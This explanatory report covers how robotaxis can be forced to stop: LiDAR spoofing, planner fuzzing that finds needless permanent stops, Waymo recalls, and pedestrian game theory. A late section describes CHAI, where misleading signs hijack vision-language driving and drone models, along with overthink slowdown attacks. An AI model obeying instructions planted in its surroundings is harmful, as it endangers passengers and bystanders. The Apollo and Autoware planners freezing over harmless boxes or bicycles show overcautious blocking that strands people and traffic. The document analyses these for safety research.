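If making a sensor useless is enough to stop the car, an outsider doesn't need to create a believable object. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that electromagnetic interference, not only light, can disrupt LiDARs. According to its abstract, the interference can affect the circuit that receives the laser light, the sensors that monitor the device, and the parts that steer the beam. The LiDAR can then malfunction, even if its design has passed strict tests for electromagnetic compatibility. These results cover only the sensor and don't show how a whole car would respond.

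The natural defence is for a car to check that its sensors are working. Sato and colleagues recommend such checks and mention that Tesla's cars show an alert when all three front cameras stop working properly. An alert is useful if someone is in the driver's seat, but a driverless car has to respond itself by relying on its remaining sensors, slowing down, or beginning its fallback. Sato and colleagues call the choice "highly scenario-dependent and an open problem".

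A spare sensor is the best remedy for blinding if it covers the same area and the attack doesn't affect it too. Adding more LiDARs may help less than expected, because LiDARs interfere with one another when they scan the same place, so only one may cover each area.

### When the sensors disagree

Combining LiDAR readings with those from cameras and radar, which is called sensor fusion, makes it harder to fool a car with false LiDAR points. If the LiDAR reports a wall and the camera shows an empty road, the software could ignore the wall. But Cao and colleagues noted that sensor fusion requires most of the sensors to be working correctly.

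In practice, the software that combines sensor data does not always weight the sensors equally. *SoK* (2025), a review that traces how sensor attacks lead to driving errors, describes several LiDAR attacks as working only if LiDAR dominates the fusion. One reason to let it dominate is that at night a camera may miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects clearly, and software that trusted the camera would drive into it. Yahia and colleagues point out that a phantom produces the same disagreement between sensors as a real object in the dark. The software can't safely dismiss the phantom, so the car may brake.

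A car should brake even for an unlikely obstacle if hitting it would be much worse than stopping for nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the obstacle is real, *C* the harm of hitting it, and *S* the harm of a needless stop. Braking is the better choice whenever *pC* is greater than (1 − *p*)*S*. If a collision is a thousand times worse than a needless stop, the car should brake once *p* exceeds about 0.1 percent. A camera showing an empty road would have to be extremely reliable to bring the probability below that. The ratio of a thousand is only an example, and the threshold would be higher on a fast road, where a sudden stop can itself cause a serious crash.

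This is why a cross-check can detect the attack and still stop the car. Yahia and colleagues suggest that when sensors conflict, the software could lower its confidence in the suspect reading or slow the car until later readings resolve the conflict. But an attacker can keep the conflict going, and the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium counts a large-scale conflict as a reason to stop in the path. Slowing down first would make the stop gentler, which protects the passengers and the car behind, but the stopped car would still block the lane.

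Comparing readings over time involves a similar trade-off. A real wall stays put as the car approaches, whereas a badly aimed laser produces an object that jumps or flickers. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which presents another LiDAR spoofing attack, cites two defences, from 2021 and 2023, that check whether readings are consistent over time. But a car at 60 km/h travels 1.7 metres between scans, so waiting for five more scans uses over 8 metres of road, which is a lot when the braking distance is 20 metres and the wall might be real. An object that stays put can also be false, since Sato and colleagues held their false wall at a fixed position on the road.

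A sensor that measures something different could provide better evidence of whether an obstacle is real. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera at the place where the LiDAR reported a phantom vehicle, and saw only the temperature of the ground. This would help rule out a pedestrian or a car with a warm engine. It is weaker evidence against a fallen crate or a car parked all night, which may be no warmer than the road. Hot weather, rain and a dirty lens also make the camera less useful. The camera could reduce needless stops, but the software would still have to decide what to do when the LiDAR reports an obstacle and the camera detects no heat from it.

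### Cheaper ways to get the same result

In a University of California policy brief, *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) scored physical attacks on how easy they were to carry out, how hard they were to notice, and how much they cost. The highest risks were printed images of things like pedestrians and cars, patches stuck to existing objects, and camouflage stickers. Light projection, lasers, sound and electromagnetic interference all ranked lower.

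The brief estimates that the equipment for a laser attack costs about $10,000 and notes that anyone in the street could see it being set up. Sato and colleagues' purpose-built system cost $2,300, and the laboratory equipment and laptop that ran it added $11,400, although cheaper parts could replace some of that. Chen co-wrote both papers and the 2019 Apollo study, so the low ranking comes from someone who has spent years showing that laser attacks work.

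None of the three measures behind the scores covers the harm an attack does, so a cheap sticker that rarely affects a car could outrank an expensive laser that causes a crash. The brief also predates the mirror experiments. A $60 mirror with no electronics is much closer in cost to a poster than to a laser, so it would probably rank above the laser.

A traffic cone costs less than even a mirror and needs no testing beforehand, and standing in front of the car costs nothing. The main advantage of spoofing is that nobody sees the cause, so a car that stops for a phantom obstacle looks broken, whereas a cone on the hood was clearly put there by someone. Sato and colleagues suggest that someone might therefore use a laser to damage the reputation of a driverless service. That motive is plausible for a competitor or a hostile state, but much less so for a protester who wants to be noticed.

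### What remains untested on commercial robotaxis

None of these experiments tested a commercial robotaxi.

| Experiment | What the researchers tested | Who or what was driving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | LiDAR on a bench, then a simulator | Apollo | Decided to stop from 43 km/h; would not leave a traffic light |
| Nassi and colleagues | Whole car | Driver-assistance system, with a human driver | Braked for a projected pedestrian |
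| Sato and colleagues, up to 60 km/h | Whole car | A person | False wall in the sensor data; no test of braking |
| Sato and colleagues, 15 km/h | Whole car | Autoware | Stayed stopped during the attack |
| Yahia and colleagues, 8 km/h | Whole car | Autoware | Full stop |
| Yahia and colleagues, over 25 km/h | Simulator | CARLA's driving program | Emergency stop and a rear-end crash |
| Bouferroum and colleagues | Recordings and a simulator | Autoware | Stopped without the defence; drove on with it |

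Cao and colleagues tested version 3.0 of the open-source Apollo software in 2019, not Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis, and a commercial fleet in 2026 may share little with that version. Autoware represents driving software in general better than it represents any company's product. In the laser test, it found obstacles with a basic method that groups nearby points together, so a false wall needed few particular features to register as an obstacle.

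These differences could make a robotaxi harder or easier to stop. It may have newer LiDARs, several kinds of sensor with overlapping views, and checks that its maker keeps secret. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that Waymo's cars may have countermeasures. Before publishing, they disclosed the weakness to the main companies that use LiDAR in highly automated cars, but they don't mention any replies. But a robotaxi also has no driver to overrule a mistaken stop, and its maker has strong reasons to make it brake for anything that might be solid.

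Someone could therefore probably make a robotaxi slow down for a false obstacle, at least briefly, but it is much less certain that they could keep it stopped. That depends on what the car does after stopping, when it has time to compare its sensor readings and contact remote assistance, which the Autoware vehicles did not have. None of these experiments tested whether a car would proceed on remote advice while its LiDAR still showed a wall.

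## Software tests that find harmless objects able to stop a car

A car can also stop needlessly when its sensors are working perfectly. In the laser and mirror experiments, the planner braked for an obstacle that did not exist. *Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes PlanFuzz, a tool built by researchers at the University of California's Irvine and Los Angeles campuses. It automatically searches for cases in which the object is real and the planner has its exact position, but the car stops even though the road ahead is clear. Cardboard boxes beside a lane and bicycles parked near an intersection were enough to cause such stops.

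PlanFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that tests other software by feeding it many generated inputs and checking for failures. Most fuzzers look for software crashes and memory errors. A planner that keeps a car waiting forever at an empty intersection has not crashed, so PlanFuzz needs another way to detect this kind of failure.

### Turning "safe to drive" into a test

The rule that PlanFuzz tests is that if the lane is safe to drive, the car should not stop. In logical notation:

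IsSafeToDrive → ¬Stop

Software can easily detect a collision, but unnecessary stops are harder to identify because there is no agreed definition of a road that is safe to drive. The software also has to ignore justified stops, such as a stop for a box in the middle of the lane.

Wan and colleagues therefore replaced "safe to drive" with conditions that a computer can check. They call the result a planning invariant. It consists of a driving situation, a set of conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour the planner should show whenever those conditions hold. When a car is following a lane, the conditions are roughly these:

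- Static objects lie entirely outside the lanes the car plans to use.
- Other vehicles are either following the car or keeping to paths that don't affect it.
- Pedestrians are off the road, and any who are walking show no intention of moving towards the car or its lanes.

If *O* is the set of objects and *C(x)* means that object *x* meets the condition for its type, the rule becomes:

(*C(x)* for every *x* in *O*) → ¬Stop

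Any arrangement of objects that meets every condition but still makes the planner stop is a violation. The researchers based the conditions on common driving norms, including a driver's handbook rule against blocking the normal and reasonable movement of traffic.

The conditions still reflect a judgement about good driving. Few people would defend stopping for a box by the side of the road, but a careful driver might well wait a few seconds for someone standing beside a crossing. Waiting there forever, as one of the planners did, is much harder to defend.

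### How the search works

PlanFuzz starts with a moment from a simulated drive in which everyone behaves normally. It adds objects at random, gives any vehicles and pedestrians a speed and a path, and moves any object that breaks a condition to the nearest position that satisfies it. It then runs the planner. If the planner decides to stop, PlanFuzz has found a violation. If not, it scores how close the planner came to stopping, keeps the arrangements that came closest, alters and recombines them, and tries again. This is a genetic algorithm in which each object is a gene.

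PlanFuzz scores each arrangement of objects by how close it brings the planner to deciding to stop. The planner's output is usually just "go" or "stop", and moving a box slightly rarely changes it, so the output gives the search almost no guidance. PlanFuzz instead uses the difference between numbers that the code compares to make the decision, such as the free width of the lane and the width of the car. An arrangement that cuts the spare width from 60 centimetres to 20 counts as progress, even though the car still drives on.

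The full version of PlanFuzz took 46 seconds on average to find a flaw. It took about 4.5 times as long without the score, and about 3.6 times as long without the step that moves objects into permitted positions. A general-purpose fuzzer found none of the flaws in 24 hours. Wan and colleagues ran the comparison from starting points where PlanFuzz had already succeeded, which somewhat favors PlanFuzz, but that alone is unlikely to explain why the general-purpose fuzzer found nothing.

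PlanFuzz gives the planner the true position, size and type of every object, so perception errors cannot cause the stops it finds. In a complete system, both perception and planning errors can occur. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested Apollo with its perception software running and found unnecessary stops caused by perception errors, including one for an obstacle that did not exist.

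### An empty lane that counts as blocked

The simplest flaw is in Apollo 5.0. As the car follows a lane, part of the planner checks whether the car has enough room. It starts with the lane's left and right edges. For each static object near the lane, it adds a 0.4-metre safety margin on the side facing the car and moves the edge inwards if the margin extends into the lane. It then compares the remaining width with the width of the car, which Apollo sets at 2.11 metres by default.

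Wan and colleagues give 2.7 metres as the minimum width of an urban lane. If there is an object just outside each edge, the calculation is:

2.7 − (2 × 0.4) = 1.9 metres

The car needs 2.11 metres, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car has no other way forward and stops permanently.

A human driver in the same lane would have about 30 centimetres to spare on each side, which is tight but passable at low speed. Apollo required 40 centimetres wherever the object was.

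Objects outside the lane can stop Apollo in this way only if the lane is less than 2.91 metres wide, because a wider lane has room for the car and both margins. Autoware, the other open-source system in the study, makes a similar check with a margin of 1.2 metres. In a highway lane 3.6 metres wide, that could leave only 1.2 metres for the car. Autoware could therefore reject lanes of ordinary width, which makes its version of the flaw considerably more serious.

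### The nine flaws

Wan and colleagues used PlanFuzz to test three planners (Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and Autoware.AI 1.14.0) on 40 simulated drives covering eight driving situations, such as following a lane, passing through an intersection and parking. They found nine flaws, seven shared by both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware.

| Software | Situation | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
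| Apollo | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A vehicle following the car | Gives up the lane change and may never arrive |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked lane | A vehicle or object in front of the one blocking the lane | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a blocked lane | A static object off the road | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Traffic light | A pedestrian standing off the road | Permanent stop |
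| Apollo | Traffic light | A pedestrian leaving the intersection | Emergency stop, possibly permanent |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Static objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Vehicles moving in other lanes | Emergency stop |

The paper's total of seven permanent stops includes the one caused by the pedestrian leaving the intersection. That case is weaker than the other six because a pedestrian who keeps walking will eventually be gone.

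One of the nine was probably a coding bug, which a patch could fix. Before Apollo briefly used the oncoming lane to pass a blocked one, it checked whether anything was obstructing its view, and that check seems to have been faulty. The other eight came from overcautious settings or rules, so the code was probably doing what its programmers had intended.

The stop-sign flaw arises at four-way stops, where vehicles go in the order they arrived. Apollo keeps a list of the vehicles and bicycles that got there first and waits for each of them to leave. It counts something as waiting if it is within a set distance of the nearest lane, but that distance is greater than the width of a highway lane. A bicycle parked off the road can therefore end up on the list, and the car keeps waiting for it to leave. Apollo has timeouts for this kind of wait, but they did not get the car moving again.

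### From the planner to a real car

Wan and colleagues tested whether the rest of the driving system would compensate for flaws in the planner. They chose three of the flaws and ran the complete driving software in a simulator more than ten times. The Autoware car stopped about 10 metres short of two cardboard boxes on either side of an empty lane. It was still there after about 30 minutes, and the researchers confirmed from the code that it would never leave. An Apollo car waited indefinitely at an empty intersection with bicycles parked nearby. Another gave up a lane change because a car was following it, and missed the best route to its destination.

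*Demo*, a short companion paper by Wan, Shen and colleagues, also shows a crash in the simulator. The Autoware car stopped sharply on a highway off-ramp because of two objects beside the road, and the car behind hit it.

The researchers then tested the Autoware flaw with real sensor data. They marked out a lane 3.5 metres wide in a car park and used a cardboard box and a trash can as obstacles. For safety, a person drove the car, a Lincoln MKZ with a LiDAR, along the lane. The team then ran Autoware's detection software and planner on the recorded data. In every frame, the software detected both objects correctly and the planner returned a decision to stop.

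This result resolves one serious doubt about the simulations, which was that noise in a real LiDAR could make the objects' measured positions vary enough to let the car through at least some of the time. It doesn't show how sharply the car would have braked or how long it would have stayed stopped, because the planner never controlled the car.

### What the tests say about commercial robotaxis

The versions of Apollo and Autoware in the study date from 2022 or earlier. Wan and colleagues confirmed that all seven Apollo flaws were also in version 6.0, the latest at the time. They did not test a commercial fleet, which would have been difficult because PlanFuzz needs the planner's source code. A company could run a similar tool on its own planner. Finding no flaws would be encouraging but would not prove that the planner had none, because the search can get stuck or miss an unusual road layout.

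The paper's best evidence about a commercial car is a passenger's video of a Waymo that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner, though they acknowledge that Waymo published no official cause. The car requested remote assistance twice, which made the problem worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come. Remote assistance ought to handle this kind of mistake well, and one video can't show how often it fails. But the video suggests that a planning error can leave a car needing retrieval.

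*SafePlanner* (2026) describes another way for Apollo to get stuck, a permanent stop at a stop sign that involves no planted object. Apollo stops by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and at a stop sign a special routine removes the wall when the car may go. In this case the car failed to change lanes and recalculated its route after its front end had crossed the stop line. The planner no longer treated the situation as a stop sign, so the routine never started and the wall stayed. Apollo's documentation describes rerouting as a way for cars that stand still for a long time to leave the road, but here rerouting led to the deadlock.

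### Planners that learn and planners that read

All three planners that PlanFuzz tested follow rules written by programmers. In 2022, Wan and colleagues described planners that learn from data as experimental and poorly suited to real roads. Researchers have since built driving systems around vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) contrasts these systems with older designs that treat perception, prediction and planning as separate steps.

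A learned model need not contain a fixed 0.4-metre margin, so it may not have Apollo's flaw in the same form. It could still have learned to hesitate near roadside objects, and that behaviour would be harder to find. PlanFuzz uses comparisons in a planner's code to measure how close the planner is to stopping, and a learned model has no such comparisons. Wan and colleagues suggest using gradients instead, which measure how much a small change in the input alters the output.

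Unlike Apollo's planner, vision-language models can also be influenced by written words. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed deceptive instructions, such as misleading signs, in view of a model's camera. They tested the method on models that controlled a drone's emergency landing, tracked objects from the air and drove a car, and on a real robotic vehicle. It consistently worked better than earlier attacks. The study covers command hijacking in general, so a forced stop is only one possible result, and a sign that made a car keep going could be much more dangerous.

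Text in a scene might also delay a machine's decision without changing it. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies words that cause a robot's vision-language model to reason for too long. If a car had to wait for the model before moving, the delay could amount to a forced stop, though a sensible design would not rely on a slow model alone.

Someone could also print an adversarial patch, a picture designed to make a model misread a scene, and put it beside a road. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) calls the resistance of vision-language driving systems to physical attacks "unclear". It compares open-source, camera-only systems in a simulator where each decision affects what the car encounters next. It emphasises the danger of unsafe driving, whereas PlanFuzz looks for cases where a car is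 safe but won't move, which a test designed to catch collisions could easily miss.

There is good reason to think that planted words can change what a vision-language system does, but much less evidence on whether an ordinary cardboard box beside the lane would stop a car driven by one. PlanFuzz's approach should still apply, because a planning invariant describes how a car ought to behave, whatever software it runs.

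### Why not shrink the margins?

The obvious reply to the Apollo example is to reduce the safety margin. For a 2.11-metre car to fit in a 2.7-metre lane with an object at each edge, the margin can be at most:

(2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 metres

Apollo would have to cut its margin by about a quarter and Autoware by about three-quarters. Even Apollo's smaller cut could be risky, because its code applies the margin to every static object along the lane, which might include a parked car whose door is about to open. The margin presumably also allows for errors in measuring where the object and the car are. PlanFuzz gave the planner perfect measurements, so its results can't show how much of the 0.4 metres a real car could safely do without.

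Wan and colleagues are cautious about this remedy for a similar reason. Developers may have already tuned the settings for safety, so reducing them could cause the crashes they are meant to prevent. In a university article by Brian Bell, Wan says it makes sense for planners to be cautious because nobody wants driverless cars "rolling around, out of control". His co-author Qi Alfred Chen adds that fatal crashes have lost companies a great deal of money and damaged their reputations. A needless stop usually does a company far less harm, even if it holds up traffic behind the car.

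The researchers favour a margin that varies with speed, because a slower car needs less room. If the margin fell to 0.2 metres at walking pace, the 2.7-metre lane would have 2.3 metres free, enough for the car to creep between the boxes. An outsider could still slow the car but no longer keep it stopped there. Choosing the right margin for every speed, vehicle and road surface would be difficult, and the researchers leave that to future work.

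Smaller side margins would also not fix most of the nine flaws. Five of the Apollo flaws came from misjudging what a vehicle, a pedestrian or a parked bicycle was going to do. For the bicycles, the planner needs a better rule for deciding what is waiting its turn. For example, it might stop counting a riderless bicycle that hadn't moved for a minute. That seems much less risky than driving closer to everything.

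Wan and colleagues also suggest detecting suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, but this seems less promising. Chen told Bell that a car cannot determine whether somebody left an object there by accident or on purpose. The distinction doesn't matter for a box that is off the road, because the car should drive past it either way.

### When the car should have stayed put

A school-bus recall shows the risk of making a car more willing to move. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. In autumn 2025, some cars stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on because their software classified them as possibly being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, traces the problem to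 an August software release. The release changed how the cars predicted what others would do, which caused the software to wrongly classify them as blocking someone. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The remedy was an update meant to stop the car from prioritizing getting out of the way when it should wait for a school bus. In November 2026 the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations under review came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Reuters report.

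Waymo's June 2026 recall covered 3,871 vehicles and involved cars that drove past traffic cones rather than stopping for them. In April, six cars in Phoenix had driven past signs closing freeway ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons, which may have combined: the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or they did not recognise the construction zone.

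In San Francisco in 2023, by contrast, a single cone on the hood could immobilise a Waymo. The filing does not connect the failure to recognise a construction zone with the cone protests, and nothing in it suggests that Waymo had made its cars less cautious in response to them. That failure is a different problem from setting the wrong margins. Different parts of the software may handle a single cone and a row of cones, so a car can be too cautious about one and not cautious enough about the other.

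Waymo updated its software in June so that the cars would recognise construction zones better, give them more weight, and slow down when they might be in one. The cars will presumably now sometimes slow for cones that don't mark a construction zone, which is an acceptable drawback on a freeway where people may be working. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that even after the update, Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed another recall, but was still working on a remedy.

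Waymo filed a separate recall the same day over how its cars respond to human instructions. On 8 May, a Waymo reached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

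The car had correctly interpreted the officer's signal and followed it, but treated the instruction as over once the officer was out of sight. The Apollo car at the stop sign made roughly the opposite mistake by waiting for bicycles that were never going to move. Changing a safety margin would not have fixed either problem, because both planners needed a better way to judge when a reason for stopping had ended.

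Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that stays put after losing sight of an officer is safer at a real police checkpoint, but a prankster could stop it with a gesture and walk away, leaving it waiting.

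## Game theory and studies of how people treat a car that always yields

Robotaxi designers sensibly treat a needless stop as far less serious than hitting someone, which lets a prankster stop the car by raising a hand. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, predicts that people will take advantage of a car that always yields. Researchers have only recently begun to test that prediction with real vehicles.

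### How little danger it takes to stop a car

Some made-up dollar figures show how lopsided the designers' choice is. The rule given earlier for braking at a doubtful obstacle becomes simpler when the danger is very small, because nearly every stop is then needless. The car should stop if:

*p* × *H* > *S*

Here *p* is the probability that driving on will badly hurt someone, at a cost of *H*, and *S* is the cost of a stop. If *H* is $10 million and *S* is $50, the two sides are equal when *p* is five in a million. The car drives on at four in a million, when the expected harm is $40, and stops at six in a million, when it is $60. This is only an illustration, and real planners don't necessarily work this way.

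It is also very hard to show that a probability is that small. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* encounters without any harm give 95 percent confidence only that the probability is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below five in a million would therefore take about 600,000 harmless encounters with the same kind of scene, and no fleet has had cones placed on its hoods that many times.

A cautious designer might have the software keep a range of probabilities of harm and act on the highest. Suppose the best estimate for an odd scene is two in a million, but the true figure could be anything from one to 20 in a million. The expected harm is $20 on the best estimate, which would let the car drive on, but $200 on the highest, which makes it stop. An outsider can then force a stop by making the scene stranger but no more dangerous, because strangeness alone raises the top of the range. A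 remote assistant who recognises the object can lower it again.

### When an outsider sets the rate

At $50 each, needless stops cost half a cent a mile if they happen every 10,000 miles, and 50 cents a mile if they happen every 100 miles. A designer can estimate the rate from how often harmless things stop the car in ordinary traffic, but that estimate doesn't predict the rate under attack, because an attacker can repeat the trick as often as they like.

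The known rate of attacks is far below the higher rate. In Denver, a rough estimate of one attack every 50,000 miles would add a tenth of a cent per mile at $50 a stop. The $50 covers only the operator's cost, not the delay to a bus or ambulance behind the car.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the car stopped only when the risk exceeded ten in a million, it would drive past a real hazard with a risk of eight in a million, accepting $80 of expected harm to avoid a $50 stop. An attacker would only have to make the scene look slightly more dangerous to stop the car. The risk of hitting someone standing directly in front of the bumper would still exceed any threshold a company could defend.

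The rule also treats each stop as a separate event with no effect on what happens next. That is reasonable for fallen branches, but people can learn from one stop how to cause another, so a designer has to consider how they will respond to the car's whole pattern of behaviour.

### The crossing game

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) models that response as a game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses. A pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk are in a similar position, because each gains by going first but a collision would be bad for both.

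The table gives illustrative payoffs, in seconds, for one encounter. Whoever yields loses one second, and a collision is as bad as losing 100. The pedestrian's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian yields | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |
| Pedestrian keeps going | 0, −1 | −100, −100 |

If the car keeps going with probability *q*, a pedestrian who crosses loses 100*q* seconds on average, and one who waits loses one second, so crossing is better only if *q* is below 1 percent. Being hit by a real car is much worse than losing 100 seconds. If it is as bad as losing 10 million seconds, *q* has to be below one in ten million.

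Pedestrians can't be sure that a human driver will stop, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary he wrote when his article first appeared online, Millard-Ball (2016) says this is why pedestrians usually yield even when they have the right of way. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted and follows the law, so people can cross in front of it "with impunity" as long as it has room to brake. One way to win at chicken is to be a "sociopath" who would rather die than swerve, which Millard-Ball argues a driverless car cannot be.

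Michieli and Badia (2018) reached a similar conclusion with a separate model in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. The pedestrian in their model hesitates in front of a human-driven car but crosses more boldly in front of a driverless one, relying on it to stop.

This boldness depends on knowing which kind of car is coming. If half the cars on a street were driverless but looked like all the others, *q* would fall only by half, which is far too little to make crossing safe. But robotaxis are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so people can treat them differently even while they are a small share of traffic.

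Millard-Ball set his scenario in 2050, when driverless cars are the norm and pedestrians cross at will in gridlocked city centres. He thought planners might respond with fences and stricter jaywalking enforcement, or might welcome the change and build streets for pedestrians. He predicted something milder than the phrase "pedestrian supremacy" suggests, telling The Register (2016) that some people would let the cars through and that city driving would be slower but still viable. He had no behavioural evidence of his own. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change*, he wanted to step in front of a driverless car but always noticed the cars too late.

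### Chicken over several turns

A real encounter lasts several seconds, and each side can watch the other before committing. Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, therefore spread the game over a series of turns and call it Sequential Chicken. The pedestrian and the car approach the same point along two rows of squares. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move one square or two. Moving slowly loses time, but arriving together is much worse for both. Neither can steer around the other, signal or stop completely.

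Solving the game means working back from the collision point. If the car is *y* squares away and the pedestrian is *x* squares away, their next moves can lead to four positions:

| | Pedestrian slow | Pedestrian fast |
|---|---|---|
| Car slow | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Car fast | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

Each *v* is the pair of payoffs that the two sides can expect from that position onwards. The value of the current position, *v*(*y*, *x*), is the pair they can expect at the Nash equilibrium of this one-turn game, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Both sides always move forward, so the calculation must end with a crash or with somebody getting across.

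When the car and the pedestrian are equally far from the collision point, each should yield with a probability that starts low and rises as they get closer. If only one slows down, the tie ends and the faster one goes first. But each side's chance of having yielded always stays below 100 percent. Fox and colleagues found that the best strategies for both sides must include some chance of a collision, at least when they can show their intentions only by their position on the road.

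Given the payoffs for a single encounter, the pedestrian has no advantage in crossing over waiting if the car keeps going 1 percent of the time. If the car keeps going less often than that, the pedestrian does better by always crossing. If both keep going 1 percent of the time, they collide in one encounter out of 10,000. A car that always yields avoids those collisions, but it loses a second in every encounter while the pedestrian loses nothing.

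A one-second delay hardly matters on a quiet street. But if a new person steps out every five seconds and takes six to cross, a car that always yields never moves. Camara and Fox (2022) conclude in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* that such a car would make no progress in a busy area if every pedestrian took full advantage of it. The car can get stuck even if most pedestrians don't do this, as long as there is always another who does.

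### Penalties milder than a collision

Nobody is likely to approve a car that deliberately hits one pedestrian in 10,000 to deter the others from blocking it. Camara and Fox call deliberately provoking an occasional crash "undesirable and unethical", and point out that the mathematics also works with smaller penalties. They mention sounding the horn to embarrass people who block the car, and spraying them with water. They studied a third option, in which the car makes people uncomfortable by coming too close.

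The milder the penalty, the more often the car has to use it. If the penalty is an unpleasant moment as bad as losing three seconds, rather than a collision as bad as losing 100, the car must keep going a third of the time, instead of 1 percent of the time, to make yielding worthwhile for people. A horn is well suited to frequent use, though the noise may bother people nearby.

Coming too close is riskier. Camara and Fox use a standard division of the space around a person, in which the intimate zone extends to 0.45 metres and the personal zone to 1.2 metres. A car that enters either zone on purpose has little room left if the person trips or the car's perception system has misjudged the distance. A small delivery robot moving at walking pace could come this close much more safely than a robotaxi.

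In the model, the side with less to lose from a collision yields less often and goes first more often. Camara and Fox suggest that this gives some drivers a reason to buy large, heavy cars. A robotaxi's weight gives it a large advantage over a pedestrian. But its operator could lose its whole business over one injury, as Cruise nearly did in 2023, so in practice a pedestrian may face an unusually weak opponent.

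### Freezing in a cooperative crowd

Camara and Fox call the stuck car an example of the "freezing robot problem". The name comes from Trautman and Krause's *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), but their robot could freeze while trying to move through a crowd even if nobody took advantage of it.

The robot's software predicts where each person will walk and keeps clear of everywhere they might be. The predictions are uncertain, so each person takes up more space in the plan than on the ground. In a dense enough crowd, these areas cover every way forward, so the planner finds no safe path and the robot stops.

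More accurate predictions help only up to a point, because a packed crowd may have no gap if everyone walks on as though the robot weren't there. But people make way for each other, and usually for a robot too. Trautman and Krause therefore proposed predicting the robot's and the people's movements together, assuming that they all cooperate to avoid collisions. The planner can then choose a path through a gap that will open only because the robot is approaching.

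This could help a robotaxi at the edge of a concert crowd, where people want the car to leave as much as its passenger does. It won't help with someone who is standing there to stop the car. The software would predict that this person will step aside and plan a path through the space they occupy, but they would stay put and the car would have to brake anyway.

### Experiments with pedestrians

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) reports the first test of Sequential Chicken with a real driverless vehicle. Each of 27 volunteers made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that chose its speed according to the model. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres a second. The volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar ratio. A person on board could stop the vehicle immediately by releasing a switch.

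The researchers recorded 572 moments at which the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to arrive together. The pedestrian ended up going first in 57 percent of them, which suggests a modest advantage for pedestrians. The experimenter started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which produced many close contests but also pushed the result towards an even split. We can therefore infer little from the figure about who would go first in a street.

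Almost nobody had yielded at four metres from the crossing point, and nearly everyone had by the time they reached it, much as the model predicts. The fit was poor within the last metre, where people yielded more often than predicted. Few encounters got that far without somebody yielding.

In the best-fitting model, the volunteers treated a collision as equivalent to a three-second delay. Soni and Fox would expect millions of seconds for a real crash, and had programmed the vehicle with a figure of 100. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second, so it was unlikely to hurt anyone, and the volunteers knew that the person on board could stop it. They may also have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than a collision.

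Three times in the 540 crossings, the operator on board had to make an emergency stop. The volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safety feature. The instructions counted an aborted crossing as a failure, so they had nothing to gain except finding out whether the emergency stop worked. Three cases are too few to give a useful rate, but they are the closest thing in the experiment to a forced stop.

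The experiment shows that people can play chicken with a slow machine roughly as the theory predicts. It had no comparison group that faced an always-yielding vehicle, so it does not show how much more they would exploit one.

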